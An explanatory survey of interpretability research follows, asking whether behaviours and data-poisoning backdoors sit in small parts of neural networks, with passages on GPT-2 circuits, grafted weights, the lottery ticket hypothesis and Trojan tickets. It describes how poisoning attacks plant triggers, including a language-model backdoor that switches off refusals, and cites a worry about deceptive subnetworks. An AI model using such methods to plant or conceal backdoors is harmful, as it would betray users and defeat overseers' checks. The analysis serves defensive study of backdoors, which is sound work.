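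Wang and colleagues did use the circuit to correctly predict a weakness in the model. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. This is good evidence that the full model uses the mechanism, because the test was run on the intact model.

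### Self-repair after ablation

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the heads that write the answer, at once, the score difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name to the output. The team identified eight of these "backup" heads.

They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step and so encourages the network to develop backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They tested it on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a given person plays.

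McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that score changes when one ablates the layer and lets all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large, since ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

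They traced this to two responses. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, as layer 20 did after they ablated layer 18. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that directly contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

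A toy model shows how strong the effect could be in principle. Suppose an input $u$ passes through a component $x$, which normally outputs $u$, and the network's output is

$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the intact network, $y = u$ and all of it comes from $x$. Setting $x$ to zero still gives $y = u$, because $f$ then produces the output, so the component isn't necessary.

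It is unclear why training would produce such spares, since the model never loses a layer in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would reward robustness. They ablated only whole layers, so their figures may not hold for single heads.

Wang and colleagues designed a stricter test, called completeness, to catch spares that a circuit leaves out. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average score difference. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the model equally, which means that

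$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. Suppose the model contains two copies of the same mechanism and $C$ is just one of them. With $K = C$, nothing is left of the circuit, but the model still works, so the gap is large.

Their circuit did well when they removed random subsets or one type of head at a time, but a search for the worst subset found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. The 26 heads evidently leave out parts of the mechanism.

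They also tried a smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score. Its score difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. But removing random subsets of heads was enough to show that the smaller circuit was less complete. Choosing circuits by sufficiency alone would therefore have favoured the worse account of the model.

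The circuit is not fully selective, since some of its heads clearly have other functions. Some are induction heads, which are known for continuing repeated patterns. After seeing "A B" and then "A" again, they help to predict "B". Removing them would probably harm the model on text that has nothing to do with indirect objects.

### Where fine-tuning puts a new skill

GPT-2 small learned to handle indirect objects while it learned everything else about English. Fine-tuning offers an easier case, because one can compare the weights before and after. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa-base, a transformer similar to BERT, fine-tuned on 13 language tasks. They copied a small set of fine-tuned weights into the pre-trained model and left all its other weights alone:

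$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = m \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-m) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

They call this grafting. To choose the mask, they started with the few weights that had changed most during fine-tuning, then adjusted the selection over 100 optimisation steps to reduce errors on the task. The final masks contained fewer than 8,500 weights, at most 0.01% of the total.

On every task with the larger of their two training sets, the grafted model kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score. In a separate test, Panigrahi and colleagues put the selected weights back to their pre-trained values and trained only those. Four of the tasks gave these results:

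| Task | Fully fine-tuned | Grafted | Only the selected weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews (SST-2) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| Topic of news items (AGNews) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 87.4 |
| Recognising duplicate questions (QQP) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 78.1 |

The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for QQP, where they are F1 scores. On the question-answer task, the grafted model keeps 96% of the fine-tuned accuracy, but the baseline of guessing already gives about 50%, so the graft recovers 91% of what fine-tuning added.

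The selected weights did much better than random sets of the same size, and better than the weights that had changed the most. They could also learn the task when trained alone, so they resemble a winning ticket as well as a circuit.

But the selected weights depend on the pre-trained weights around them. Panigrahi and colleagues also searched for masks that would work without further training when all other weights were set to zero, as in ordinary pruning. Even masks that kept 90% of the weights failed. Chen and colleagues' winning tickets in BERT worked with far fewer weights, but they were trained after pruning. The pre-trained model already handles language, and the 8,500 weights make only a small change that adapts it to a particular question, so that change needs the other weights to work.

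The result also depends on how the fine-tuning was done. Panigrahi and colleagues mainly used plain stochastic gradient descent. When they fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, a widely used alternative, they found no small graft that worked well. They found small grafts again when they added a penalty on how far the weights moved. So two models can have the same skill but differ in how concentrated it is.

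In a further experiment, they fine-tuned one model on eight datasets at once and searched for a separate mask for each. The masks overlapped very little. Grafting the weights for one task helped that task and a few similar ones, and hardly affected the others. The benefit was not always mutual. The weights for one paraphrase task helped with duplicate questions, but not vice versa. Combining the masks of several tasks kept around 70% of the accuracy gains on those tasks.

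These results support sufficiency and show some separation between skills. They leave necessity open. To test it, one would keep the fine-tuned model and return only the selected weights to their earlier values:

$$m \odot \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-m) \odot \theta_{\text{ft}}$$

If the skill survived, the remaining fine-tuned weights would contain a second copy of it. Fine-tuning can change hundreds of millions of weights, so there is plenty of room for one.

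Finding where a model stores something also doesn't necessarily tell you where to edit it. Researchers often support a claim about location by editing the model there and checking that its behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) finds that where a fact appears to be stored in a language model does not predict where editing works, and that edits elsewhere can work better.

A successful edit at the suspected place doesn't show that the edit had to be made there, or that it was the best place. An edit later in the network can override a fact without changing the weights that first retrieve it. This weakens editing as evidence that facts have specific locations, though they may still have them. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour therefore has to test whether the removal worked.

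### When training changes only some of the weights

Some kinds of training leave most weights unchanged, even though they aren't designed to. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. Across seven algorithms and ten models, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, counting changes of up to 0.00001 as no change. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86% of the weights stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts, left 6% to 15% unchanged.

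The changed weights only loosely fit the description "small subnetwork". In one of the 7-billion-parameter models, 23% of the weights changed, or about 1.6 billion. The changes were spread at similar rates across nearly every layer and weight matrix, except the normalisation layers. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the changes, which is the number of independent directions in which each weight matrix changed. It averaged over 99% of the maximum, so a few directions can't summarise the changes.

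They then repeated two of the training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed by the end of the original run. Every weight in the new models was within 0.0001 of its value in the old ones, and the new models did slightly better on tests. For instance, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% when all weights could change.

This is less surprising given that the mask came from the finished run. Training would have left the frozen weights in place anyway, apart from the roughly 8% that moved and came back in one run. A winning ticket's mask also comes from a finished run, but the ticket has to work with all the other weights set to zero, whereas here they keep their pre-trained values.

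For the same reason, two of the tests become trivial. If $m$ marks every weight that changed, then grafting those weights onto the old model simply gives the new model:

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + m \odot (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) = \theta_{\text{new}}$$

Copying all the weights that training changed into the old model produces the new model, and returning them to their old values restores the old one. The changed weights, taken together, are therefore sufficient and necessary for everything the training added, but this doesn't show which of them matter for any one behaviour.

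Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared 60.5% of their changed weights, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the data and the algorithm differed too, one run's changed weights included 59.1% of the other's, compared with 23.0% by chance. So the same weights tend to change across runs, but a substantial minority differ even when only the seed is different.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. Reinforcement learning usually trains on text that the model already tends to produce, which requires little change to the weights. In one model, supervised training on its own filtered answers also left about 90% of the weights unchanged. After preference training on unfamiliar text, only 6.8% stayed the same. A backdoor response that the model would otherwise almost never produce is more like the unfamiliar text, so there is little reason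 to expect that learning it would change only a few weights.

### Transformers trained to have small circuits

Ordinary training doesn't favour compact circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training to favour them. After each step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

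They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the training text. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer with the same overall loss.

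The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An early MLP layer computes one signal for whether a token opens a string and another for whether the mark is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

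A suitable mask can get useful behaviour even from random weights, so the search might have created the ability instead of finding it. Gao and colleagues therefore also ran the opposite test, deleting only the circuit's nodes from the full model, and its performance on the task became far worse. This shows that the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. Neither the GPT-2 circuit work nor the grafting experiments established both.

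Researchers could also use the circuits to predict how the full model would fail. One model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a "bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did get the depth wrong on long lists, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

It is less certain that these components serve only one behaviour. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The others may serve different behaviours. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that concepts in the harder tasks are still spread over nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in ordinary models.

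*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, unlike the weights of the ordinary transformer Pythia-70m. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. Even a weight with a clear function may therefore contribute to more than one behaviour.

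Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match leading models. The researchers have begun to connect the two kinds by training a sparse model together with translators, called bridges, between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. When they switched the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary. For now, the small circuits show that a network can keep simple behaviours in compact parts if training pushes it to do so, but the ordinary models people download aren't trained that way.

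### Several circuits, several ways to ablate

Even a circuit that passes a test perfectly may have rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For each circuit, they measured the share of inputs on which its output $S(x)$ differed from the network's output $g(x)$:

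$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[S(x) = g(x)]$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. Many different circuits had an error of zero. For a single circuit, there were also several ways to read its neurons as logical operations. When they started from a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found two different algorithms that both fitted perfectly, each in several places.

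XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can match the network on all of them much more easily than on 100,000 sentences. A language model also has far more possible circuits, and nobody can list them all. The experiment shows that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique answer, but it doesn't show how many alternatives a circuit in GPT-2 has. The backup heads and the smaller circuit suggest that it has some.

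Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this is a problem. It may not be if an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour or let somebody control it, because several explanations may do that. Other possible responses are to tighten the criteria or to require that an explanation pass several kinds of test.

If several small parts of a network can each perform a behaviour, that matters more to somebody who wants to remove the behaviour, because they have to remove all of those parts or find a component that every one of them depends on.

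A circuit's faithfulness score, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, also depends on how researchers ablate (remove) the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly unimportant details of the ablation change these scores a great deal. They conclude that the scores partly reflect the researchers' choices, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform.

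For example, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside the GPT-2 circuit with averages over sentences with three different names. These averages keep the grammatical information but contain no sign that a name has been repeated, so the circuit has to detect the repetition itself. Every original sentence repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have included that sign, and a circuit without any heads for detecting repetition might have scored well. Setting the outputs to zero would have removed the grammatical information too, and in practice it gave noisy results.

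The 87% figure therefore depends on both the circuit and the kind of ablation used. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own use of averages. They think full confidence would require a form of causal scrubbing, a stricter method that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

### Results by test

| Part | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Selective? | Better than a random part? | The only such part? |
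|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 circuit for names | Largely (87%), with all MLPs kept | Not the name movers | Unlikely, as some heads have other uses | No direct comparison | No, a smaller circuit scores as well |
| Grafted weights in RoBERTa | Yes, on top of the pre-trained weights | Open | Open, though tasks overlap little | Yes | Open |
| Weights changed by reinforcement learning | Yes, by construction | Yes, by construction | Open | Overlap between runs exceeds chance | Repeated runs change partly different weights |
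| Circuits in weight-sparse transformers | Yes, at the chosen loss | Yes | Only in part | No direct comparison | Open |

None of these parts passes every test. The evidence is strongest for sufficiency, but sufficiency helps a defender least, because removing a sufficient part may leave a backup in place. The one direct demonstration that a small circuit is both sufficient and necessary comes from models trained to be sparse. In ordinary transformers, a small part can account for most of a behaviour while the rest of the network supports it, partly duplicates it, or takes over when that part is removed.

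## Does a localised backdoor follow from the lottery ticket hypothesis?

Networks contain small winning tickets, so it seems natural to conclude that a backdoor sits in a small part of the network too. Written out in full, this inference needs five premises:

1. A network contains a small subnetwork that matches it after training alone.
2. This also holds for poisoned training data.
3. The matching subnetwork reproduces the triggered behaviour as well as the ordinary behaviour.
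4. The trained network runs the trigger through that subnetwork.
5. The part that serves the trigger is separate from the part that serves clean inputs.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several authors state parts of it, but apparently none states all of it. Chen and colleagues explicitly connect lottery tickets to backdoors. They report observing that triggers survive pruning better than ordinary abilities do, but they don't deduce this from the hypothesis.

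The closest argument on the alignment forums is Abram Demski's, as summarised in the post *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. The worry is that "there may be deceptive subnetworks within any randomly initialized dense network", where "deceptive" roughly means that they would do well in training without sharing the designers' goal. The post treats the success of data poisoning as a sign of this. If such subnetworks exist, a training method that avoids introducing deception wouldn't be enough, because they would be there from the start.

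A commenter on the post replies that a rock "contains" deceptive agents in the same sense, if one views it as a giant mixture of computations. Malach and colleagues' theorem supports this reply, because it implies that a large enough random network very probably contains subnetworks with backdoors as well as subnetworks without them. Successful poisoning shows that training can produce a backdoor, but it doesn't show that the backdoor existed beforehand.

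Another comment suggests that Demski had a stronger "tangent space" hypothesis in mind, in which training discards every ticket that scores less than perfectly and picks one of the rest at random. The trained network would then use its ticket by definition. But a ticket in this sense is a version of the whole network with slightly different weights, so it isn't located in any particular part of the network.

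### Training a ticket on poisoned data

The evidence for the first premise is good, at least when the network has plenty of spare capacity and rewinding is allowed. The second premise is plausible because the hypothesis doesn't require correct labels, so a stamped picture of a dog labelled "ship" is a training example like any other.

Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested tickets found by training on poisoned data in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and a server combines the results, so smaller networks reduce both computation and communication. The team used a variant of the method that chooses the ticket very early in training and removes whole channels (a filter together with its output), in this case 30%, 50% or 70% of the channels in two convolutional networks.

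With a white square as the trigger, the VGG-16 ticket with 70% of its channels removed reached 92.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.6% for a ticket from clean data. Its ASR was 96.7%, slightly above the unpruned poisoned network's 95.6%. On CIFAR-100, the ticket's clean accuracy was 63.0%, 7 points below the unpruned poisoned network's, but its ASR was still 90.6%.

However, Yin and colleagues retrained each ticket on clean data before measuring its clean accuracy, and on poisoned data before measuring its ASR, so the two figures come from different sets of weights. They show that the same pruned structure can learn either task well, but not that one small network does both.

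The third premise doesn't follow from the first two, because accuracy on a test set without triggered images doesn't depend on the trigger. Adding some triggered images to the test set doesn't necessarily make it follow either.

Suppose that 1% of the test images carry the trigger and the attacker's label. A poisoned network with 94% clean accuracy and an ASR of 97% scores

$$0.99 \times 94\% + 0.01 \times 97\% = 94.03\%$$

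on this mixture. Now take a ticket that has 95% clean accuracy but has not learned the trigger, and gives stamped images the attacker's label only 1% of the time. It scores

$$0.99 \times 95\% + 0.01 \times 1\% = 94.06\%$$

So the ticket meets the accuracy condition without having the backdoor. A gain of one point is realistic, since some of the original CIFAR-10 tickets beat their full networks by more than three points. To rule out such a ticket, one must also require a high ASR.

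In practice, a ticket will often learn the trigger anyway, because every round of iterative magnitude pruning trains the surviving weights on the poisoned data again. A high attack success rate at the end therefore shows that the smaller network can learn the trigger, not that the full network stored it in those weights. A random subnetwork with enough spare capacity might learn it just as well.

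### Two networks with the same outputs

The inference fails at the fourth premise, that the full network runs the trigger through the ticket. Loose statements of the hypothesis make this premise easy to miss. *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the hypothesis as the claim that networks "get most of their performance from sub-networks that are already present at initialization". *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* describes the hypothesis's core intuition as "only a small subset of weights is critical for performance".

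Calling those weights "critical" suggests that the trained network would fail without them. Frankle and Carbin report only that the subnetworks can be trained to comparable accuracy, so the full network may still rely on other weights.

A small invented example shows why matching outputs can't settle the matter. On a clean image, the score of the correct class is 4 points above that of the attacker's class. The trigger adds 6 points to the attacker's class, so on a triggered image that class leads by 2:

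$$s_{\text{attacker}} - s_{\text{correct}} = -4 + \sum_i v_i h_i$$

The activation $h_i$ of hidden unit $i$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $v_i$ is the weight from that unit to the attacker's class. The sum covers only units that respond to the trigger.

In design A, one hidden unit with an output weight of 6 carries the whole effect. In design B, sixty units respond in exactly the same way and each has an output weight of 0.1. Both sums come to 6, so the two networks give the same outputs on every image. They react very differently to damage (assuming that it leaves the clean margin of 4 alone):

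| | Lead of the attacker's class in A | Lead of the attacker's class in B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network, clean image | −4 | −4 |
| Intact network, triggered image | 2 | 2 |
| One trigger unit removed, triggered image | −4 | 1.9 |
| Twenty-one trigger units removed, triggered image | Only one to remove | −0.1 |
| All output weights below 0.2 removed, triggered image | 2 | −4 |

Removing a single unit disables the backdoor in A. In B, removing twenty units produces a tie, and disabling the backdoor requires removing twenty-one. Pruning by weight size, by contrast, leaves A's backdoor working but erases B's, because all sixty of B's weights are below the threshold.

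The hypothesis is compatible with both A and B, because they have the same clean accuracy and the same ASR, and it only concerns how the accuracy and training time of a ticket compare with those of the full network. Either network could also be described as having a backdoor that is "robust to pruning", depending on the kind of pruning used. A trigger that survives the removal of small weights probably depends on large ones, as in A, whereas a trigger that survives the removal of individual units may be spread out, as in B.

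Design B also has no single subnetwork where the trigger is located. Any 41 of its sixty units are enough to carry it, since together they add 4.1 points, and there are about two quadrillion ways to choose them. No single unit is necessary. Real networks may also contain many different subnetworks that are each enough to carry a trigger.

Bebchuk and Shavit describe the tickets in their toy networks as preserving a scaffold from which further training rebuilds the computation. If the same is true of a backdoored network, the ticket would show where training can build a trigger detector, but not where the full network built one.

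### One ticket for the whole task

If the first four premises were true, one small subnetwork, with perhaps 10% of the weights, would match the full network on both clean and triggered images, and the full network would use it for both. The backdoor would then be in the same small part of the network as the ability to classify ordinary images, so a defender who removed that part would lose the classifier too.

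The fifth premise therefore needs its own evidence, and the others somewhat count against it. Separation would require at least two subnetworks with little overlap, one for the trigger and one for everything else. The hypothesis implies only that there is one subnetwork for the whole task. Frankle and Carbin hoped that a ticket found on one task might be useful for many others, which wouldn't make much sense if each behaviour had its own ticket.

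Yin and colleagues compared tickets from clean and poisoned data. They fixed all random seeds, so that two runs on the same clean data gave identical masks and only the poison could cause a difference. They conclude that poisoning changes the ticket's structure, but that most of the neurons that matter for clean accuracy stay in it.

Their figures support the second half of this conclusion less well than they seem to. Part of their evidence is a map of the channels that survive when 30% are removed, and most of these are the same in both tickets. Two random masks that each keep 70% of the channels would also share, on average, 70% of the channels they keep. The VGG-16 tickets for CIFAR-10 shared about 76%, if the reported similarity score is the share of channels on which two masks agree.

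The comparison is more informative when 70% of the channels are removed, because two random tickets would then share only 30% of their channels. With the white-square trigger, the clean and poisoned masks for VGG-16 agreed on 77.4% of all channels, which means that the two tickets shared about 62% of their channels, well above chance. For ResNet-18, the masks agreed on 58.3%, which gives an overlap of about 30%, no more than chance.

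Low overlap doesn't show that the trigger has its own part either, since changing some of the data can alter training and change which channels end up useful for ordinary images. Some evidence suggests that poison has a specific effect. When Yin and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among ten simulated devices and poisoned the data on three of them, the tickets from the seven clean devices resembled each other more than they resembled the poisoned ones. This difference can help a server spot a suspicious device, but it doesn't identify the channels that carry the trigger.

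More direct evidence comes from searching a backdoored model for the trigger's circuit. For example, *SafeSeek* (2026) claims to have found backdoor circuits that make up less than 4% of a language model's parameters and can be removed without harming general performance. If that is right, the fifth premise is true of those models, but the lottery ticket hypothesis gave no reason to expect it.

### Why a trigger might be localised anyway

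Backdoor triggers may still be localised even if the lottery ticket hypothesis doesn't imply it. The best reason to expect this is that a trigger is usually a very simple rule. A network has to cope with different shapes, distances and backgrounds to recognise a ship, but it needs only one hidden unit to recognise a bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. That unit needs one incoming weight, a bias and one output weight. The rule has no exceptions in the training data, and the rest of the image doesn't matter.

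Networks may also learn such a rule early, because it reduces the error on every poisoned example and doesn't depend on first learning to recognise objects. A trigger detector that forms before the network has good features for ships and dogs overlaps little with those features. This order of learning is a conjecture, and it applies only when the poison is present from the start of training.

A simplified calculation shows how training could keep the rule in a few places. Hold the hidden layer fixed and consider only the weights $v_i$ from the hidden units to the attacker's class. With the usual loss for classifiers, one training step on a poisoned image changes each of them by

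$$\Delta v_i = \eta\,(1 - p)\,h_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p$ is the probability that the network already gives to the attacker's class, and $h_i$ is again the activation of unit $i$. As $p$ approaches 1, the change approaches zero. Once a few weights make the trigger work reliably, poisoned images hardly put any pressure on the network to build a second mechanism.

Units that respond strongly to the trigger also gain disproportionate influence over the attacker's class. A unit contributes $v_i h_i$ to the score, so the increase in its contribution is proportional to $h_i^2$. A unit that responds three times as strongly as another gains nine times as much influence.

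A clean image from any other class changes the same weights by $-\eta\,p\,h_i$, which lowers the weights from units that ordinary images activate. Clean images therefore do not reverse the increase in weights from units that respond strongly to the trigger and not at all to clean images. This favours a part that is both small and selective, provided that such units exist or training can easily create them.

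Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) give a related reason why a backdoor in a language model might be localised, in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. A model learns its general abilities from large amounts of varied text, so it has many redundant ways to perform them. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning is learned from a narrow set of examples, which may "carve out a sparse, localized circuit". Their pruning tests supported this hypothesis for a backdoor that stops the model from refusing harmful requests, but not for one that makes its tone strongly negative.

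This is the most promising argument for localisation, but it doesn't use lottery tickets. It depends on what the backdoor does and how the attacker trained it. A narrow training set doesn't guarantee a concentrated result. In the experiments with grafted weights, the researchers couldn't find a small graft when they changed the optimiser.

### Why it might be shared or spread out

The main argument against localisation is that training tends to reuse features the network has already learned. If existing units respond even partly to the trigger, strengthening their connections to the attacker's chosen output may reduce the error faster than building a new detector. This applies especially to fine-tuning, where the attacker adds the backdoor after the model has learned many features.

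One trigger in *ToxScreen* shows what reuse might look like. Hughes and colleagues trained models to react to phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the poisoned training data. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised to the broader category of prominent US political figures, although a detector for the exact phrases would also have fitted the training examples. The model presumably knew that category before fine-tuning and also needs it for ordinary questions about politics, so removing the units that represent it would harm the model's clean behaviour. The evidence for generalisation is somewhat uncertain because Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor was easy to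 disturb in general, and random tokens unrelated to the trigger had a median ASR of 53%.

The triggered behaviour can reuse existing parts of the model too. A backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests only has to connect the trigger to something that suppresses refusal, because the model can already answer questions. The new connection might be small even if the parts at both ends are large and serve many other purposes. A defender would then have to cut the connection, because removing the parts at either end would damage the model.

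Attackers need only a few poisoned examples, but this isn't evidence that the backdoor is localised either. In the formula above, even one poisoned image changes the weight from every active hidden unit to the attacker's class.

The same formula can also produce design B. If sixty units respond equally to the trigger and start with equal output weights, every step changes those weights equally, so no single unit comes to dominate.

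Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, can reinforce this. If we count only the output weights, the penalty is $6^2 = 36$ for design A and $60 \times 0.1^2 = 0.6$ for design B. So if sixty suitable units already exist, using all of them gives a much lower penalty.

Weight decay favours spreading the trigger over existing detectors, but this preference disappears if training has to build the detectors as well. Suppose a unit turns the trigger into an activation using an incoming weight $u_i$, so that it adds $u_i v_i$ to the score (ignoring biases). The smallest possible value of $u_i^2 + v_i^2$ for a given product is $2u_i v_i$. This comes to 12 for one unit with a product of 6, and also to 12 in total for sixty units with a product of 0.1 each, so the minimum penalty doesn't depend on how many detectors training builds.

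The disagreement therefore comes down to what the network can already detect when it is poisoned. A backdoor is most likely to occupy a small, separate part of the network when the trigger is an odd pixel pattern and the network is trained from scratch. When the trigger is a familiar concept in a fine-tuned language model, the backdoor is much more likely to share parts with ordinary behaviour. Even a small part might be impossible to find in practice, since theoretical work such as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) shows that, under assumptions about computational hardness, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can find.

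## Pruning a poisoned image classifier until only the trigger works

The most direct way to test whether a few weights can carry a trigger is to remove nearly all the others and see whether the trigger still works. In the *Quarantine* study, Chen and colleagues pruned poisoned image classifiers until about one weight in 2,000 remained. One of the resulting networks could hardly recognise ordinary images, but it still gave 94% of triggered images the attacker's label.

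Chen and colleagues wanted to detect backdoors without any clean images, since someone who receives a suspicious model or dataset may not have any. An earlier study had pruned backdoored networks and then fine-tuned them on clean data, so either the pruning or the clean data could explain any weakening of the backdoor. Chen and colleagues therefore used only the poisoned data throughout.

### How they made the pruned networks

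The researchers used four convolutional networks (ResNet-20, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and DenseNet-100) and three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a nine-class version of ImageNet). In the basic attack, they stamped a small grey or coloured square in the upper right corner of 1% of the training images and labelled these images "class 1". The square measured 5 by 5 pixels on the CIFAR images.

Chen and colleagues also tried a clean-label attack, which uses no false labels. They changed the pixels of class 1 images slightly, so that another classifier would misread them, and then added the trigger. The pixel changes make the usual features of the class unreliable, so the network learns to rely on the trigger. According to their supplement, they altered every training image of the class, which is 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but they give 1% as the poisoned share for both attacks.

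They then applied iterative magnitude pruning, removing 20% of the remaining weights per round and rewinding the rest to the values they had after the third pass through the data. They trained the network on the same poisoned data in every round, for 200 passes on the CIFAR sets.

At each sparsity of interest, they tested the network right after pruning, with the remaining weights at their trained values, because resetting them would erase anything the network had learned about the trigger. They call this pruned network, $m \odot \theta$, a Trojan ticket. For comparison, they trained a copy of each ticket on the poisoned data for $k = 10$ more steps with the same mask, which gave the fine-tuned network $m \odot \theta^{(k)}$.

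### A ticket with about 135 weights

Below 90% sparsity, the tickets kept both their clean accuracy and their ASR. With further pruning, clean accuracy fell faster than ASR, and above 99% sparsity it was far lower. Chen and colleagues' main example is a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with the coloured trigger. With about 0.05% of its weights left, it had an ASR of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%, where guessing gives 10%. They call this a winning Trojan ticket and report similar tickets for the other networks, datasets and triggers.

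The paper doesn't give the number of remaining weights, but we can estimate it. A standard ResNet-20 has about 268,000 weights in its convolutional layers, and 34 rounds of pruning leave $0.8^{34}$ of them, or about 135, an average of seven per layer. The network's filters consist of nearly 30,000 grids of 3 by 3 weights, so at least 99.5% of the grids are empty. Information can still get through because a ResNet has skip connections, which carry the input of each block of layers around the block. If a block has no weights left, its input continues to the next one.

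The ticket may contain trained parameters besides the 135 weights. Pruning usually leaves the biases and the normalisation layers intact, and these layers rescale and shift the output of each filter. A standard ResNet-20 has about 1,400 such parameters, ten times the number of surviving weights. They can make the network favour one class whatever the image shows, though they can't detect a pattern by themselves.

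### Does the ticket answer "class 1" without the trigger?

A network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "class 1" has an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. The winning Trojan ticket comes close to both figures, so its high ASR may have little to do with the trigger. This objection is an inference from the definitions of the two measures. Chen and colleagues don't discuss it or report how often the ticket labels untriggered images "class 1".

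The published figures can't rule it out. Imagine a ticket that ignores the trigger completely and labels the 10,000 test images as follows:

| Test images | Labelled "class 1" | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images of class 1 | 945 | 945 |
| 9,000 images of other classes | 8,504 | 193 |
| All 10,000 | 9,449 | 1,138 |

The imaginary ticket has a clean accuracy of 11.38%. Stamping the trigger on the images doesn't change its outputs, so it still classifies 94.49% of them as "class 1". Chen and colleagues calculate the attack success rate (ASR) over all test images, so the ASR is also 94.49%. The ticket therefore reproduces both published figures without having a backdoor.

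A ticket that labels almost every clean image "class 4" but switches to "class 1" when the trigger is present could produce the same figures, and it would be an excellent trigger detector. Measuring $r_0$, the share of the same images that get the attacker's label without the trigger, distinguishes the two and takes a single run over the clean test images. The trigger's real effect is the ASR minus $r_0$, which is zero for the hypothetical ticket in the table and more than 90 points for a good detector.

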